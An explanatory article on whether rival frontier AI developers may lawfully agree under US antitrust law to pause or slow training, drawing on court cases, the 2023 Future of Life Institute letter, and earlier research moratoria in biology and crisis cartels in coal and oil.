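# Whether competing AI developers may lawfully agree to pause or slow frontier training

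## What a pause agreement is, and how US antitrust law tests it

A pause agreement is an understanding between competing AI developers to stop, delay or slow the training or release of their models. People who propose one usually want to give safety researchers and governments time to catch up before somebody builds a system that nobody can control. Such an agreement may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. Judges have long counted agreements to make less of a product among the worst of these. It is unsettled whether a pause for safety falls into that category, or whether developers could defend it as a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

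### What a pause would stop

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Training starts with a long run, often of several months, in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers inside a model until it predicts text and other data well. In shorter rounds of training after that, the model learns tasks such as answering questions and writing software. After testing, the developer releases the model through an app, through a paid connection that other companies build into their own software, or sometimes as a file that anyone can download.

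Rivals could agree on a limit at any of these points. They could halt training runs for a fixed period, as the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked the whole industry to do in 2023. They could keep training but cap the computing power used in a single run. They could set a capability ceiling, which limits how capable a model may be but doesn't govern how developers test or secure it. Or they could finish their models and hold back the release.

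Some plans combine several of these. Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others also stop work on similar models, keep them off the market and publish no related research until the problem is under control.

### When rivals have agreed

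Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. Because nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court has read the section to ban only unreasonable restraints, and it reaffirmed that reading in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). A plaintiff must therefore prove an agreement between separate parties, an unreasonable restraint on competition, and an effect on interstate or foreign commerce. The commerce requirement is no obstacle when the products are sold worldwide.

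Competitors can form an agreement under antitrust law without signing anything. Felstead quotes a Justice Department manual under which an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between two competitors is enough, and prosecutors need not show that anyone acted on it. Rules that competitors adopt through an association also count as agreements, because the members control those rules. If the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) wrote a pause into its membership terms, the pause would therefore be an agreement among its members, whatever the Forum called it.

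Section 1 does not apply to a firm that pauses on its own, because the firm has made no agreement. This is true even if the firm acts under public pressure and even if its rivals then pause too. Conscious parallelism, in which competitors act alike because each watches the others, is not illegal by itself.

This is less reassuring to a cautious developer than it sounds, because a company that stops while the others continue mostly just loses its place. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a joint pause hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement. These include firm commitments, notices to the other parties, compliance checks and consequences for cheating. A vague pause would be safer in court, but it would probably be ineffective.

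### The per se rule and college football

Under the per se rule, courts condemn a small class of agreements without asking whether the restraint was reasonable. The plaintiff wins by proving that the agreement exists and belongs to the class, whatever the defendants' reasons and even if they have evidence that it harmed no one. The Court in *American Express* described the class as restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", and added that typically only horizontal agreements, meaning agreements between competitors, belong to it. Price fixing is the familiar example. Another is the output restriction, in which competitors agree to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would.

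The passage Felstead cites against a pause comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about college football. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, had limited how many games its members could put on television. No college could appear more than six times in two years, and the NCAA's contracts with the networks fixed the total number of games. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia wanted to sell more games and sued. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven members of the Court, reasoned that a ceiling on the number of games was a limit on output, and stated the general rule: "Horizontal price fixing and output limitation are ordinarily condemned as a matter of law".

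The NCAA's limits began as a pause. In January 1951 a committee warned that television was hurting stadium attendance and that colleges had to act together, so the association declared a moratorium on televised games and commissioned research into the effects. When the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would keep televising its games, the association declared it a member in bad standing, four colleges refused to play there, and Pennsylvania gave in. Thirty years later a more elaborate version of the limit was still in force. The Court's 1984 ruling covered only the later plan, but the history shows that a temporary restraint among rivals can last for decades.

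Stevens stated the rule but did not apply it. Teams cannot sell a football match without agreeing on rules such as the size of the field. Because some horizontal restraints in such an industry are "essential if the product is to be available at all," he thought the NCAA should have a chance to justify itself, but it failed to do so. The trial court had found that colleges left to themselves would televise many more games, and that the networks were paying high fees because the NCAA kept games scarce.

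Lawyers call a limit on competition a naked restraint if it serves no wider joint project. For example, two developers with no other joint work create a naked restraint if they agree that neither will start a larger training run before next year.

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. Two developers who build a safety-testing system together, and agree not to sell competing systems during the project, could argue that this restriction is ancillary and should be judged under the fuller test, the rule of reason.

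A bare pause does not fit the football exception well, because AI developers can put a model on sale without each other's consent, whereas teams need that consent to play a match. Developers might do better to argue that a safety pause is something new. Felstead lists a lack of judicial experience among the grounds on which courts may decline to apply the per se rule, citing *Board of Regents*. In that opinion, however, Stevens wrote that his decision did not rest on inexperience. He allowed in a footnote that inexperience counsels against extending per se rules, but added that limits on price and output are generally suspect enough for courts to condemn them without studying the special features of an industry.

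Later Supreme Court language is more favorable to the developers. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the Court wrote that judges should condemn outright only those restraints they know well enough to predict the result in almost every instance. A developer's lawyer would argue that no judge knows verified safety pauses that well, and a plaintiff's lawyer would answer that judges know output limits very well. The plaintiff seems to have the stronger argument against a flat halt among the leading companies. The question is more open for a pause that begins only when an independent tester finds a dangerous capability, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in that case.

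### The quick look

The "quick look" is a shortened test that falls between condemnation on sight and a full trial. Judges use it when, in the words of a 1999 case that Felstead quotes, an observer with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement would harm customers. The plaintiff can then skip the expensive work of defining a market and proving the defendants' power in it, and the defendants must justify the arrangement straight away. The Court took a similar approach in the football case, *Board of Regents*. It held that a naked restriction on price or output needs no proof of market power, and it put a heavy burden of justification on the NCAA.

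For decades the quick look helped only plaintiffs. In *Alston* the NCAA, defending its limits on what colleges may give their athletes, asked for a quick look in its own favour. The justices refused because the association's members together controlled the market for the athletes' labour. But they accepted that some joint ventures are so plainly harmless that a court can approve them at a glance. Their example was a venture among moving companies with about 6 per cent of the market. If those firms had cut back, competitors with the other 94 per cent would have taken the business. *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022), a law review article, criticises this as giving defendants a new advantage in a decision that most people saw as a victory for plaintiffs.

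Frontier developers who agreed to pause could hardly argue that they lack market power. A pause is worth having only if it covers the companies that would otherwise race ahead, and those companies make up most of the frontier. Including more of them would make the pause more effective, but it would also increase the members' combined market power.

### The rule of reason, step by step

Agreements that escape the shorter tests go to the rule of reason, in which a court compares an agreement's harm to competition with its benefits to competition. The Court set out the order of proof in *American Express*, a dispute over contract terms that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards:

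1. The plaintiff proves that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof is evidence of reduced output, higher prices or lower quality. Indirect proof is market power, plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

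The Supreme Court followed the same sequence in *Alston*. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether there is a fourth step, in which the judge weighs any remaining harm against any remaining benefit.

The governments suing American Express lost on the first of these burdens, partly because card transactions had kept growing. A plaintiff challenging a pause would have an easier time, since the agreement itself records what the developers have promised not to make. The Court in *American Express* also noted that its earlier cases on agreements between competitors had not required a precise definition of the market.

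The developers would first run into trouble when they had to justify the pause, because a "procompetitive" justification must show a benefit to competition, not to the world in general. Under *Board of Regents*, courts look at a restraint's effect on competition, and good motives do not save one that harms it. The Court had already refused in 1978 to let a society of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety. The developers also could not avoid the problem by defining the pause as part of their product. In *Alston*, the NCAA argued that unpaid athletes were part of what made college sport a distinct product, and the Court replied that nobody can make a restraint immune by relabelling it a product feature. Defining "safe AI" as AI that no signatory has trained past a certain level looks like the same move.

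There is also the matter of who benefits. The comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), argues that older precedents forbid a court to excuse harm in one market by pointing to gains in another. The NCAA's rules hurt athletes and were supposed to please television viewers. The justices left the point undecided because the athletes had not raised it. A pause would be more exposed to this objection than the NCAA was: customers for AI models would bear the cost, while the main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would go to the public at large, most of whom are buying nothing. (Customers would like to survive too, of course, but that is a benefit they share with everybody, and it does not come to them through competition.)

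If the developers got past all this, the plaintiff would then propose less restrictive ways to achieve the same end, perhaps shared safety tests, common security rules, or delaying the release of models rather than halting their training. Under *Alston*, defendants need not have chosen the least restrictive means available, and the trial judge in that case struck down only rules that were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". A pause with a clear trigger and a clear end would be easier to defend on this point than an open-ended one.

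### What counts as output in AI

The discussion so far has not defined "output." Its meaning was clear in the football case, where the unit was a televised game. Frontier AI has no equally obvious unit, and no US court appears to have chosen one.

A judge could measure output by counting models. Each new frontier model would then correspond to a televised game, and a pause would cap the number released to the public. Felstead reaches a similar conclusion by defining output restrictions to cover the "production, development, or availability" of products, which includes training as well as release.

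Customers mostly pay to use models, though, rather than to own them, either by monthly subscription or by the amount of text processed. In *American Express* the Court measured the output of card networks in transactions, and found that it grew 30 per cent between 2008 and 2013. A halt to training would not at first reduce output measured in a similar way, because every model already released would stay available and use of them could keep growing during the pause.

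Customers would lose the better model that would have come next. That loss could count as a loss of quality, since a capability ceiling is most naturally a limit on quality. In *American Express*, the Court listed lower quality separately from reduced output, as a harm that a plaintiff proves with evidence under the rule of reason. The developers would argue that a model less likely to deceive its users or help an attacker is a better model, so the time spent making it so improves the product.

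The loss could also be delay, since products on sale get no worse during a pause but improve later than they otherwise would. A plaintiff could cite a footnote in *Board of Regents* to argue that this delay is a harm. The footnote repeats an older statement that the Sherman Act rests on a belief that competition produces "the greatest material progress". But that statement describes the statute's purpose and does not establish that slower progress is an output limit under the per se rule.

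The test a court applies can depend on what it counts as output. If the output is new models, a flat halt among rivals limits quantity, and the per se rule may well apply. If the output is the use of models, the plaintiff has to argue that the halt reduced quality or slowed development. Judges have less experience with such claims, so the rule of reason becomes more likely, with experts disputing how good the missing models would have been. A promise to hold back finished models is hard to defend under either definition, because the sellers are keeping an existing product from buyers. A cap on computing power limits an input rather than the product, but it may also be treated as an agreement among buyers, since developers who agree to use less computing power will probably buy fewer chips. *Alston* also involved buyers, colleges that had agreed on terms for athletes' labor.

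Felstead treats a coordinated pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A judge would probably see a flat halt the same way, at least at first. Subtler readings of "output" are more likely to help developers whose agreement lets training continue under conditions.

### Who can sue, and what a violation costs

Both federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, can bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their states' own antitrust laws. Customers and other private plaintiffs can also sue, and according to the Federal Trade Commission they bring most antitrust cases.

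A violation of Section 1 is a felony. The maximum fine is $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for any other person, and the maximum prison term is ten years (U.S. Code, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*). A general federal sentencing statute allows a higher fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the offence. It would be odd to prosecute companies for a pause they announced publicly and explained on safety grounds, but the wording of Section 1 does not exempt it.

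Private suits are the more realistic threat. A customer who wins recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages), and a class action can combine the claims of millions of customers. Proving the loss would not be simple, because the plaintiffs would have to put a price on a model that was never built. Still, as Felstead notes, a developer's general counsel has to consider the risk of years of litigation, whatever the outcome, and the fact that state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials have decided not to. Encouragement from the Justice Department would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

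### Pause proposals, 2023 to 2026

- **2023:** The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls on all AI developers to pause training runs for six months.
- **2023:** Alaga and Schuett propose pauses that begin when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.
- **November 2025:** Felstead's paper includes "developmental pauses" in a list of ways for rival developers to collaborate on safety.
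- **March 2026:** Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress permit output restrictions tied to specific safety triggers.
- **By June 2026:** Anthropic states that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

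## Calls by scientists to halt research, from Asilomar to the 2023 AI letter

Biologists have several times agreed to stop research that worried them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the halt in genetic engineering that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for pausing AI training. Nobody appears to have brought an antitrust case against the biologists, but most of the reasons they were safe from one do not apply to companies that compete for customers.

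### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was using genes from SV40, a tumour virus, to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that this DNA could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

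Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked. Several scientists took the matter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who asked Berg for advice. In April 1974 Berg gathered seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, the group asked researchers to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the experiments were those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

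Many scientists disliked the request, but everyone observed it, Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar, on the California coast. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money, issued those rules in July 1976. For the most dangerous experiments, it required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving.

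The moratorium therefore lasted about seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or two years if it ended with the federal rules. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) uses the later end date. The feared dangers never appeared. Berg and Singer, who both helped organise the conference, wrote twenty years later that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

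The moratorium was mostly a matter of pure science, as people usually remember it, but commercial interests were already close. Berg and Singer note that useful products took longer than scientists had expected, and that their number grew steadily only from the mid-1980s. Still, Stanford filed a patent application on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Both men had signed Berg's letter, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. If the halt had come five years later, some of the people complying with it would have been business rivals.

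### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Critics feared an accident, or that somebody would use the published details to make a weapon. In January 2012 influenza researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered any research leading to H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals, according to *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues.

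The sixty-day pause lasted a year. Forty scientists declared it over on 23 January 2013, saying that some countries had finished reviewing their safety rules and others were close. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Fouchier planned to restart within weeks, but only the part of his work that the NIH did not fund. Kawaoka could not restart any of his until US agencies settled their guidelines. The funder's decision therefore still limited both men's research after their own agreement had ended.

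Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, called ending the pause "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently compared the risks and benefits. His criticism of the process was fair, since the researchers who wanted to do the experiments had decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. A pause run by AI companies would invite the same complaint.

### Heritable genome editing and mirror life

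In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit and pass on. A few months earlier, a scientist in China had announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The group wanted nations, rather than laboratories, to make the commitment, and suggested a first period of perhaps five years in which no country would allow any clinical use.

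In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Nobody has yet built one, but the scientists warned that human immune systems might not recognise such an organism and that it might spread unchecked. They recommended that researchers not try to create one and that funders not fund attempts, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

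Some of the 2019 signers had founded competing gene-editing companies, but those companies were developing treatments for existing patients and were not selling edited embryos. So even here the signers were not giving up products they sold against each other.

### Why nobody sued the biologists

No court has ruled on any of these halts, so the explanation has to come from general doctrine. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only restraints of "trade or commerce", and a university geneticist who postpones an experiment usually isn't withholding anything from a buyer. Private plaintiffs must also show an injury to their business or property, and it is hard to identify anyone who could have done so in 1974 or 2012. The federal government could have sued without showing such an injury, but it was funding much of the work and writing the safety rules.

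Antitrust case law was also more favorable to scholars when Berg's letter appeared than it is now. Marjorie Webster Junior College, a for-profit women's college in Washington, had sued a regional association that refused to accredit profit-making colleges. A trial judge found an antitrust violation in 1969, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Marjorie Webster Junior College v. Middle States Association* (1970). Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that Congress had designed the Sherman Act for business, "not for the noncommercial aspects of the liberal arts and the learned professions". An incidental effect on trade did not violate the Act unless the association intended to affect the commercial side of the profession.

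As an example of what would be enough, Bazelon described the association refusing to accredit colleges that bought textbooks from a supplier who gave its members no discount, where the commercial motive would be obvious. He also suggested that the association might have lost if it had been an ordinary trade association regulating its own industry. The geneticists of 1974 resembled neither example, but an association of AI developers would look a lot like the second.

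In June 1975, four months after Asilomar, the Supreme Court held in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and it refused to exempt the learned professions as a class from antitrust law. The justices allowed in a footnote that a profession's "public service aspect" might justify treating a particular practice differently, but they have since read that footnote narrowly, most of all in the 1978 engineers' case. Courts now ask whether the conduct is commercial, and a professional title or a charitable purpose does not settle that question.

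### Student aid at MIT and the Ivy League

From 1958, MIT and the eight Ivy League universities met as the "Overlap Group" to decide how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. They agreed to give aid only for financial need, never for merit, and to use a shared formula for what each family could afford. The Justice Department sued in May 1991. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* describes a conspiracy to restrain price competition in undergraduate education.

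MIT appealed after losing at trial. In *U.S. v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit majority held that the agreement involved "trade or commerce", even though the members were nonprofit institutions. But it declined to apply the per se rule and sent the case back because the trial judge had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications". A lawyer defending an AI pause could cite that language, which is rare in antitrust law because courts normally count only benefits to competition.

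They are hard to apply to an AI pause because the judges used them in a different setting. MIT ran its undergraduate programme at a loss and could have filled the entering class with students who paid full tuition. Instead it gave money away, and the agreement was part of how it did so. A company that stops training a better model gives its customers nothing, even if stopping loses it a lot of money.

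Judge Weis, dissenting in *United States v. Brown University*, would have gone further, because he thought student aid was charity and outside the Sherman Act altogether. He recalled that when an exemption for temperance societies was proposed in 1890, Senator John Sherman replied that they no more needed one than churches or schools did. Weis also borrowed an example from an antitrust treatise, in which two philanthropists agree that one will care for the homeless on the east side of town and the other on the west. He added that such an agreement would still be outside the Act if the two were business competitors, as long as they were dividing charity.

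AI developers might like to be those philanthropists, since they would be giving up revenue for the public good. On Weis's reasoning, though, what matters is the activity that they restrain. Training a model in order to sell access to it is ordinary commerce, and stopping for noble reasons does not make it charity. (Weis was also outvoted.)

The universities may have done little harm. *Antitrust and Higher Education*, an economic analysis of the case, found that their agreement had no effect on the average tuition students paid. The Justice Department sued anyway, and more than two years later the appeals court sent the case back for further argument.

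### Nonprofits, professional bodies and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has less power over nonprofits than the Justice Department. Its statute covers corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, which excludes most genuine charities. But in California Dental Association v. FTC (1999), the case that produced the "rudimentary understanding of economics" test, the Supreme Court held that the FTC has authority over a nonprofit that provides substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members.

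The Future of Life Institute is probably outside the FTC's reach, but the Frontier Model Forum may well be within it. OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit would not help it much, because a for-profit company sells its models. The limit on authority over nonprofits applies only to the FTC, so other plaintiffs can still sue a nonprofit under the Sherman Act.

The law on professions may offer a narrower route. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that AI engineers could form a body like the American Medical Association, with ethical standards that forbid members to build unsafe systems. A court might apply the rule of reason if the standard came from a professional body, did not directly affect price or output, and corrected a market failure such as clients' inability to judge the work. The paper claims only that a lawyer could respectably argue this. A rule about how engineers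 must test a model might meet the condition on price and output, but a ban on training a bigger one would probably fail because it plainly affects output.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

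The signers also proposed that, during the pause, the labs and independent experts jointly write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research and the sale of existing models could continue. The signers quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" (computing power) used for new models, and said that point had come.

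In its answers to questions nine days later, the Future of Life Institute said that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. Its staff thought that the developers would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would "alleviate that pressure". This is a sensible diagnosis of a race, but a commitment among competitors to relieve that pressure is close to what Section 1 forbids, since the statute exists to keep competitors under pressure from each other.

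The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Early signers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Several had a commercial interest in AI. Fortune (2023) listed Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which makes a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI lab Conjecture. Reason (2023) noted Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's DeepMind, whose signature did not bind her employer. According to *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023), Musk advised the institute and helped fund it. He had also incorporated his own AI company, X.AI, earlier that month.

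SFist's *1,100 Tech Bigwigs Urge We Immediately Pause AI Research for Six Months* (2023) accused signers with less successful AI products of hoping to catch up while OpenAI paused. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, thought six months was too short for that. But the accusation was plausible because the letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A developer with weaker models could have kept training until it matched GPT-4, while OpenAI could not have trained a stronger model.

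The letter was not an agreement between competitors. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofit groups, and the other signers first heard of it when they were asked to sign. Mostaque and Leahy did not promise that their companies would stop. An enforcer could have asked whether an executive who publicly urges rivals to halt has made an invitation to collude, which US agencies may challenge even if nobody accepts. No enforcer seems to have pursued this.

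### What lawyers wrote at the time

Lawyers wrote little about the letter, and mostly addressed its fallback request for a government moratorium. In April 2023, John Villasenor published one of the few legal analyses, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, at Brookings. He thought that no US government body had clear authority to order a halt, and that the First Amendment might protect a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. He came closest to discussing antitrust when he considered the FTC imposing the moratorium, observing that an agency meant to protect competition would be pushing companies "to act in lockstep". He did not discuss what would happen if the companies coordinated a pause without an order.

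Urs Gasser, an expert on the governance of digital technology, criticised the idea of a pause on policy grounds in an interview for TUM, *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). A year after the letter, Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, complained that the debate had "largely been bereft of legal analysis". He had searched two internet forums popular with AI safety researchers for the court cases he considered most relevant to a pause and found no mention of them. Those cases concerned free speech and software, however, and he too was writing about a government ban.

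*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) had described the conflict between competition law and cooperation among AI companies two years before the letter, and called it underexplored. It seems to have remained so in the spring of 2023. One likely reason is that nobody expected the companies to agree to a pause, so their lawyers had no agreement to worry about.

### Asking the government for a moratorium

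Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that would restrain competition, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which is named after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to jointly seek legislation, even if they hope to damage their rivals. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the protection extends to lobbying executive officials. The doctrine does not protect sham petitioning, in which a company uses the process to harass a competitor and does not care about the result.

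The doctrine clearly covers the letter's fallback request for a government moratorium. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all have signed a petition for a six-month government moratorium, whatever their motives. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of the leading companies took this safer course by asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

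The request to the labs is different, because companies that stop training together are not petitioning the government. Saying that they were also pressing Congress to act would not change that. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that they were free to lobby for better pay, but that their joint refusal to work was illegal per se.

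A political boycott can fall outside the Sherman Act when the boycotters have nothing to sell. Weis cites a 1980 appeals court decision that the Act did not cover the National Organization for Women's boycott of Missouri over the state's failure to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment. Developers who stopped work until Congress regulated them would have a better motive than the Washington lawyers, who wanted higher fees. But like the lawyers, they would be sellers jointly withholding what they sell, and that similarity seems more important than the difference in motive.

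### If the developers had accepted

Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each replied that they would stop for six months if the others did. Each would have made a promise in return for the others' promises, which is plainly an agreement. The institute's two conditions would then have helped a plaintiff, who could have cited the public, verifiable promises as proof of an agreement and the inclusion of all key actors as proof of market power.

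Separate announcements might not have protected the developers from liability. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, and added that it was enough for each to join the scheme knowing that it called for joint action. A plaintiff would have compared the institute's letter with the cinema chain's. The comparison is imperfect, because the cinema chain wanted to protect its own ticket sales and the institute had nothing to sell. Modern courts also require more than parallel conduct before they infer a conspiracy. But the institute had publicly proposed a joint plan to a small group of competitors, and a developer that stopped soon afterwards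 would have had to show that it had decided alone.

The companies' best defence would have relied on the shared safety protocols. If writing them was a legitimate joint project, the pause might have counted as an ancillary restraint. The companies would then have had to explain why they could not write the protocols while training continued. They could have answered that the next models might be dangerous before the protocols were ready. This is a serious safety argument, but it does not show that the halt was necessary to write the protocols, and a plaintiff would probably have called them an afterthought to an agreement to limit output.

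The day after the letter made the news, Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. No developer paused in the months that followed, so no court had to decide whether an agreement to pause was lawful. Felstead attributes the lack of a pause to the race between developers, since no company could be confident that the others would stop too.

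## Agreed cutbacks in a troubled industry: American coal and Irish beef

Coal producers, oil companies and beef processors have at different times told judges that competition was ruining them and that they had to act together. Unlike most of the biologists who halted their experiments, these companies had products to sell. Lawyers use the term "crisis cartel" for an agreement among competitors to cut capacity or keep goods off the market because, they say, unrestrained competition will ruin the industry. Supporters of an AI pause make a similar argument about the race between developers.

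### Distress coal

In December 1931 a group of southern coal producers set up a joint selling agency, Appalachian Coals, Inc. According to Kimmel (2006), in *How and Why the Per Se Rule Against Price-Fixing Went Wrong*, it had 137 owners. Their mines had produced 74 per cent of the coal from mines that sold on the open market in 24 counties of Virginia, West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee.

The producers complained most about "distress coal". Coal comes out of the ground in mixed sizes, but most customers wanted only one, so a mine filling an order for large lumps was left with small ones, which it eventually shipped without a buyer. Storage fees built up until somebody bought the coal, often at a very low price. The agency would sell all its members' coal at the best prices it could get and divide the orders among them if there were too few. It would also check buyers' credit, advertise,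 and research better ways to burn coal.

The government won an injunction before the agency had sold any coal, as Time reported in 1933. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 13 March 1933, by eight votes to one (Ballotpedia's *Appalachian Coals, Inc., et al. v. United States* records Justice McReynolds as the dissenter). The majority saw the agency as a "fair and open endeavor to aid the industry". It concluded that the members had neither the intent nor the power to fix market prices, because plenty of other coal would compete with theirs. It let the trial court reopen the case if the agency restrained trade unduly once it was running.

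Kimmel writes that most scholars regard the decision as a lapse, in which the justices lost faith in free markets during the Depression and approved a price-fixing cartel. Kimmel thinks the justices were right. One small mine can't predict which sizes of coal its next few customers will want, but orders placed with 137 mines average out. A shared agency could therefore match orders to coal that was already lying in heaps, which would reduce waste without reducing the amount of coal sold. Kimmel adds that a joint venture that reduced distress coal by cutting production would have been anticompetitive.

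Neither reading helps AI developers much. If the scholars are right, the case was a mistake that courts are unlikely to repeat. If Kimmel is right, the case protects joint projects that make an industry more efficient, which might include a shared safety-testing system but does not include a halt to training.

### Distress gasoline

Seven years later, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the US Supreme Court heard a similar argument from the oil industry, and this time upheld criminal convictions.

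Oil producers had been pumping too much since about 1926, and the discovery of the huge East Texas field in 1930 made the surplus much worse. At one point crude oil sold for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners had little storage and few regular customers, so they dumped "distress gasoline" at whatever price they could get. Low prices also threatened the public interest, because owners abandoned their weaker wells when the price fell below the cost of pumping, and changes underground often made it impossible to reopen them. Those wells held about 40 per cent of the country's known reserves.

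Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, federal officials tried to help by approving several programmes in which large companies bought up the surplus, but these did not work well. In early 1935 the large companies began new programmes without the approval the Act required, and they continued them well into 1936, long after the Act had expired.

The large companies bought gasoline on the spot market, where refiners sold single loads for immediate delivery. According to the indictment, spot sales made up less than 5 per cent of the gasoline sold in the Midwest. But the companies also sold gasoline to more than 4,000 wholesalers under contracts that tied the price to the spot price, so buying up a fairly small surplus on the spot market could support prices across the region.

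An appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider whether the programmes were reasonable. The Supreme Court reversed, because reasonableness was not a defence. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that Congress had not allowed "the age-old cry of ruinous competition" to excuse price fixing, and that only Congress could change this. He thought that if courts weighed the evils of competition, they would have to decide in every price-fixing case whether the price was reasonable.

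Douglas distinguished *Appalachian Coals* rather than overruling it, reasoning that the coal agency had no plan to fix prices in the general market and that any effect on them was incidental and speculative. This left room for joint projects that affected prices only incidentally, but almost none for competitors who set out to rescue their industry from low prices.

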